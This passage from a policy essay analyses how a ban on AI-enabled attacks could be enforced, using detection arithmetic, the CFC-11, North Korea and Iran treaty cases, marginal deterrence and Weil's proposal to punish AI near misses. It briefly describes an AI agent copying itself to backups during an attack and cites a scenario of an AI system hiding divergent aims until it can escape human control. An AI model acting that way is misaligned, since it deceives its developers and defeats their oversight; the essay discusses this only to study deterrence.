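The economist George Stigler drew a less comforting conclusion from the same formula in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970). A criminal who offends n times faces at least one conviction with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows, so criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums. A state choosing between years of theft and one strike has the same incentive if the strike takes a single step, but a strike that takes ten steps carries the same risk as ten thefts.

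### Few steps, lawful steps and shared weaknesses

AI could reduce the number of steps in an attack. If one agent can find a flaw, enter a network and copy itself to the backups in a single operation, the victim may get three chances to catch it instead of ten. If p is 0.2, the attacker then has a 51% chance of finishing, which is enough to tempt a complying state.

Many of the steps may also be lawful. A government can build a data centre, train a model to find software flaws and test it on its own networks without breaking a ban on attacking foreign ones. The rival may see all of this and have no grounds to punish it. If seven of the ten steps are lawful, only three can be punished, and the chance is 51% again. The parties can write a wider ban that covers some of the preparation, but they would then have to give up harmless work that looks the same.

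The calculation also assumes that every step gives the victim a fresh chance to catch the attacker, but one hidden weakness could remove all ten chances at once. The attacker might have an informer in the victim's security agency, or secret access to the monitoring software. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker has such an advantage, and that the victim otherwise has a 20% chance of catching each step. The chance of finishing uncaught is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.107, or 29% instead of 11%. The victim could hardly tell from its own records, which would show that it catches 16% of steps on average. If it assumed that the steps were independent, it would put the attacker's chance of finishing uncaught at 17%. An attacker that knows it has an informer expects to succeed every time, so the average catch rate does not protect the victim against it.

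Finally, the victim may detect a step but not act on it, for the reasons Iklé gave or because the attacker has kept the step small, as in salami tactics. If the victim detects 20% of the steps but acts on only half of those, p is 0.1 and the attacker's chance rises from 11% to 35%.

Nobody has tested these assumptions on an AI agreement, but the histories of three other treaties give some idea of how often governments get a warning and how they respond.

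### CFC-11, a violation that stopped

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 2010 it has banned nearly all new production of one of them, CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) reported that emissions were rising anyway, by an estimated 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* (Rigby) dates the change to 2013, when the amount of the gas in the air began to fall more slowly, so the increase went unreported for about five years.

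The violators could hide their factories, but scientists could still detect the gas because it mixes into air that they sample all over the world. These samples didn't show who was responsible, but journalists and environmental investigators soon found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

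People disagreed about how much harm the delay had done. NOAA, the US agency that led the research, said in its release *Emissions of an Ozone-Destroying Chemical Are Rising Again* that the damage should be minor if someone found and controlled the source soon, but it expected substantial delays in the ozone layer's recovery otherwise. The industry body EFCTC thought the effect would not be significant even if the emissions continued. Nobody can take back the gas already released, and natural processes remove only about 2% of it a year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so about 36% of each tonne will still be in the air after fifty years.

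The case suggests that a slow warning can still be useful. Five years at 13,000 tonnes a year comes to 65,000 tonnes, which is a real loss, but everyone could still respond. The case is weaker evidence about punishment, because other governments pressed China at treaty meetings but imposed no sanctions, and the companies that gained from the violation were subject to Chinese law. China's government also had much less reason to protect a few foam makers than it would have to protect its own military project.

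### North Korea's fourteen years of warnings

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, began work there in 1992. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation, but the inspectors' samples soon indicated that there had been several. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

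The next year, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor, enough to yield plutonium for several weapons. The United States considered bombing the site, pressed for sanctions, and in October 1994 signed the agreement that froze the reactor in return for aid. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions. The freeze collapsed in 2002 over the secret enrichment programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and on January 10, 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006.

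The IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. In 2005, during talks among six governments, North Korea promised to disarm, but it did not do so. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme on October 14, 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea tested five more weapons between 2009 and 2017.

Roberts had described part of the difficulty two years before the withdrawal. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the others have little reason to join in a costly response. Middle Eastern members of the NPT, for example, had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance. The countries that did feel threatened had to consider that Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery.

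North Korea's nuclear programme produced at least six warnings between 1992 and 2003: the plutonium samples, the refused inspection, the unloaded fuel, the enrichment programme, the expulsion of the inspectors and the withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If each had an independent 20% chance of provoking a response strong enough to end the nuclear programme, North Korea would have had a 26% chance of getting past all six. But the chances were not independent, because the fear of a war that could destroy Seoul applied every time. A single shared cause like this can prevent every response.

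The 1994 agreement still kept the reactor from producing new plutonium for eight years. A response that only buys time is useful if the victim uses the time to build defences or if the violator's government changes, but neither was enough in this case.

### Iran's shrinking breakout time

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed its limits around a response window, which they measured by breakout time. For Iran, this meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least 12 months once Iran had carried out the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits achieved this by reducing Iran's capacity to enrich uranium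 and capping its stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%, whereas weapons need about 90%. The 12-month estimate covered only the plants that Iran had declared, and American officials thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and then reimposed the sanctions that the deal had lifted. The IAEA verified Iran's first breaches of the deal's limits in July 2019. In February 2021, Iran also ended the extra monitoring that the deal required.

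| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | Two to three months |
| From January 2016 | At least 12 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |
| October 2026 | Unclear |

When the time needed for a breakout shrinks from a year to a week, inspectors have to discover it about 52 times as fast to have the same chance of catching it. Governments had longer than a week to respond, since Iran would still have needed to build the weapon. American officials estimated that this would take about a year in 2022 and several months in 2023.

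There was plenty of warning before the forceful response in June 2025. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and on June 12 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel started bombing that day. The United States soon joined in, and over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, so Israel and the United States were responding to Iran's ability to build weapons soon, without proof that it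 had decided to build them.

The bombing seems to have added a few months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Aaj News' *US intelligence* cites anonymous sources who said that before the June strikes, American agencies had estimated this time at three to six months, and that afterwards they estimated it at about nine months to a year. These estimates cover the whole weapon, so they aren't comparable with the breakout times in the table. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what effect those strikes, and further ones that began in February 2026, have had. American and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment this year.

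The bombing also left the IAEA unable to monitor most of the programme. Its inspectors could visit every declared site until June 2025 and have not seen the bombed ones since. In September 2026 the UK, France, Germany and the United States said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency had been unable to see the highly enriched uranium for over a year. By mid-November the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, into tunnels under a mountain after the 2025 strikes.

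Iran ties the inspectors' loss of access directly to the attacks. On November 13, the Associated Press reported that Iran had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Three days later, Iran said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war permanently ends. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports one official's suggestion that requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. It also notes that there is no verified evidence of Iran using the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb. On November 19, the four Western governments again pressed Iran to readmit the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

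Iran would keep some of its gain even if it returned fully to the 2015 limits. State Department officials expected its breakout time to be less than a year in that case, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Its engineers would still have that knowledge if bombs destroyed the machines.

| Case | Did a warning come? | Did a response follow? | Was the gain reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
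| CFC-11 | Yes, after about five years | Yes, mainly from China's own authorities | The extra emissions ended, but the gas remains for decades |
| North Korea | Yes, 14 years before the test | A freeze in 1994, but no UN sanctions between the withdrawal and the test | No |
| Iran | Yes, from 2019 | Sanctions, talks and bombing | Partly, but the uranium is unaccounted for and the knowledge remains |

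All three warnings came early enough for someone to act, and the results depended on what governments were able and willing to do next. Three cases are too few to show how often warnings come in time, and violations that stay hidden don't appear in the record. AI violations would probably be harder to detect. A reactor or an enrichment plant takes years to build and leaves physical traces, while much of the preparation for a cyberattack looks like ordinary spying.

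### Why a harsh penalty can make the next step tempting

The United States restored its sanctions on Iran while Iran was still keeping to the limits, which left Iran with less to lose by exceeding them. This is a problem of what economists call marginal deterrence, which means grading penalties so that someone who has committed a small offence still has a reason not to commit a larger one. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000.

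In the hacking example, if a rival responds to a theft by ending the ban for good, the thief's payoff falls from 3 to 1 per period. A decisive attempt is still worth 7s, so the thief is now tempted to make one whenever s is above 1/7, or 14%, instead of 43%. Under a milder penalty that leaves the thief with 2 per period, the limit is 2/7, or 29%. But the milder penalty deters theft less, because it takes away 1 per period instead of 2. At δ = 0.9, the victim then has to trace 1/9 of thefts to deter them, instead of 1/18.

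| Response to small violations | Violator's payoff per period | Share of small violations to trace | Chance of success above which a decisive act tempts the violator | Lowest p that deters it if a strike takes ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | 43% | 8% |
| Milder penalty | 2 | 11.1% | 29% | 12% |
| End of the ban | 1 | 5.6% | 14% | 18% |

How much this matters depends on how well the victim can detect preparation for a strike. If it catches each of ten steps with probability 0.2, the attacker has an 11% chance of finishing, and even a state under the harshest penalty will hold back. If the probability is 0.1, the attacker's chance is 35%. A complying state still holds back, but a state under either penalty goes ahead. The danger is greatest when the violator responds to a penalty by keeping inspectors out, as Iran has done at the bombed sites. If that lowers the probability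 of detection from 0.2 to 0.1 per step, the attacker's chance of finishing triples while the chance of success it needs to go ahead falls by two-thirds.

A state with a payoff of 1 may have even less reason to hold back. If it could avoid the initial loss when caught early, being caught would leave its payoff unchanged, so any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

False accusations have the same effect. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the extra punishment a person can expect for being guilty. A state that obeys the ban but loses its benefits anyway has a payoff of 1, and its limit is 14%, the same as if it had stolen the drawings.

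Stigler wanted both the penalty and the chance of punishment to rise with the seriousness of the offence. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) worked out the best penalties for an authority that monitors all levels of an activity at the same rate but can punish them differently. They found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. Applied to the hacking ban, this would mean tolerating a few trivial intrusions so that the expected penalty for intruding into a command network stays clearly higher. A victim with few investigators could also grade its response by assigning them mostly to intrusions that might be preparation for a strike.

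The victim could also keep the harsh penalty for thefts and threaten something worse after a failed strike. The limit for a state at 1 would return to 3/7 only if a failed strike left that state with −2.5 per period. That threat goes well beyond ending the ban, and the state has to believe it.

A temporary punishment is usually easier to arrange. Suppose the victim suspends the ban for five periods. At the start, the thief's average payoff over the whole future is about 2.2, so the limit is 31%. With one period left, the limit is 40%. To deter theft this way, the victim has to trace about 14% of cases, slightly more than under the milder permanent penalty. But the temptation to attack fades as the suspension nears its end, instead of lasting indefinitely as it does under a permanent penalty.

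### Weil's case for punishing near misses heavily

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay compensation. Suing after such a catastrophe would be useless, much as punishing a successful decisive act would be. Weil therefore wants courts to make AI companies pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

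An article in Noema describes such a near miss. An AI system reveals that its aims differ from those its developer intended, but it does limited harm, and someone will probably reprogram it or shut it down. Ordinary damages would cover only that harm. But by releasing the system, the developer also risked that it would be shrewder and serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control.

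Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year, which the developer can ignore because it could never pay $1 trillion. If the system also has a 1% chance each year of a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would make the developer bear the full expected cost. If near misses were as rare as the catastrophe, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay either.

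In a comment on the proposal, Weil agrees that it would work poorly if decision-makers expect few warning shots, because it can deter large incidents only when likelier small ones are associated with them. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI makes the same concession. Punishing preparatory steps depends on a similar condition, since both methods need a lesser event that usually comes first, while someone can still impose a penalty.

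Companies could also respond by preventing the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a developer that eliminated 90% of its near misses this way would cut its expected damages from $100 million to $10 million. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, with the largest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would find that link difficult to measure, particularly for a catastrophe that has never happened.

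### When to grade penalties and when to front-load them

Stigler and Weil consider different kinds of offender. Stigler's thief chooses how much to steal and can switch to a larger crime if the penalty for a small one is too high. Weil's developer doesn't want a catastrophe but takes a risk that sometimes causes a small accident and might one day cause an enormous one. A heavy fine for the small accident gives it no reason to cause the large one. Heavy penalties for near misses therefore suit carelessness, such as releasing a dangerous system without enough testing, while penalties graded by severity suit a government that cheats deliberately and might go on to a decisive act.

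An intrusion into a command network is a deliberate violation and also a near miss, because the intruder may be a few steps from a strike. Both arguments therefore favour a heavier penalty than for the shipyard thefts. To grade penalties this way, the two governments must agree beforehand on which networks are off limits, and each may hesitate to tell the other where its most important systems are.

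The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. At δ = 0.9, a single fine of 20 costs the violator as much as losing 2 in every period from then on. Until the violator pays, it is as tempted to attack as it would be under the permanent loss, because attacking would let it avoid the fine. Once it has paid, its payoff is 3 per period again and the limit returns to 43%. With the refundable deposits that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, an intermediary already holds the money, so the violator can't avoid the penalty by attacking. A government that lost its deposit would still have the whole value of the ban to protect if it stayed in the agreement and paid a new deposit.

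Governments have a reason to hide accidents that carry heavy penalties. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents, and neither is likely to report one promptly if the report could cost it billions. A much lower penalty for a government that reports its own accident within hours would reduce this problem, and the early report would help the other government respond in time if the accident was still spreading.
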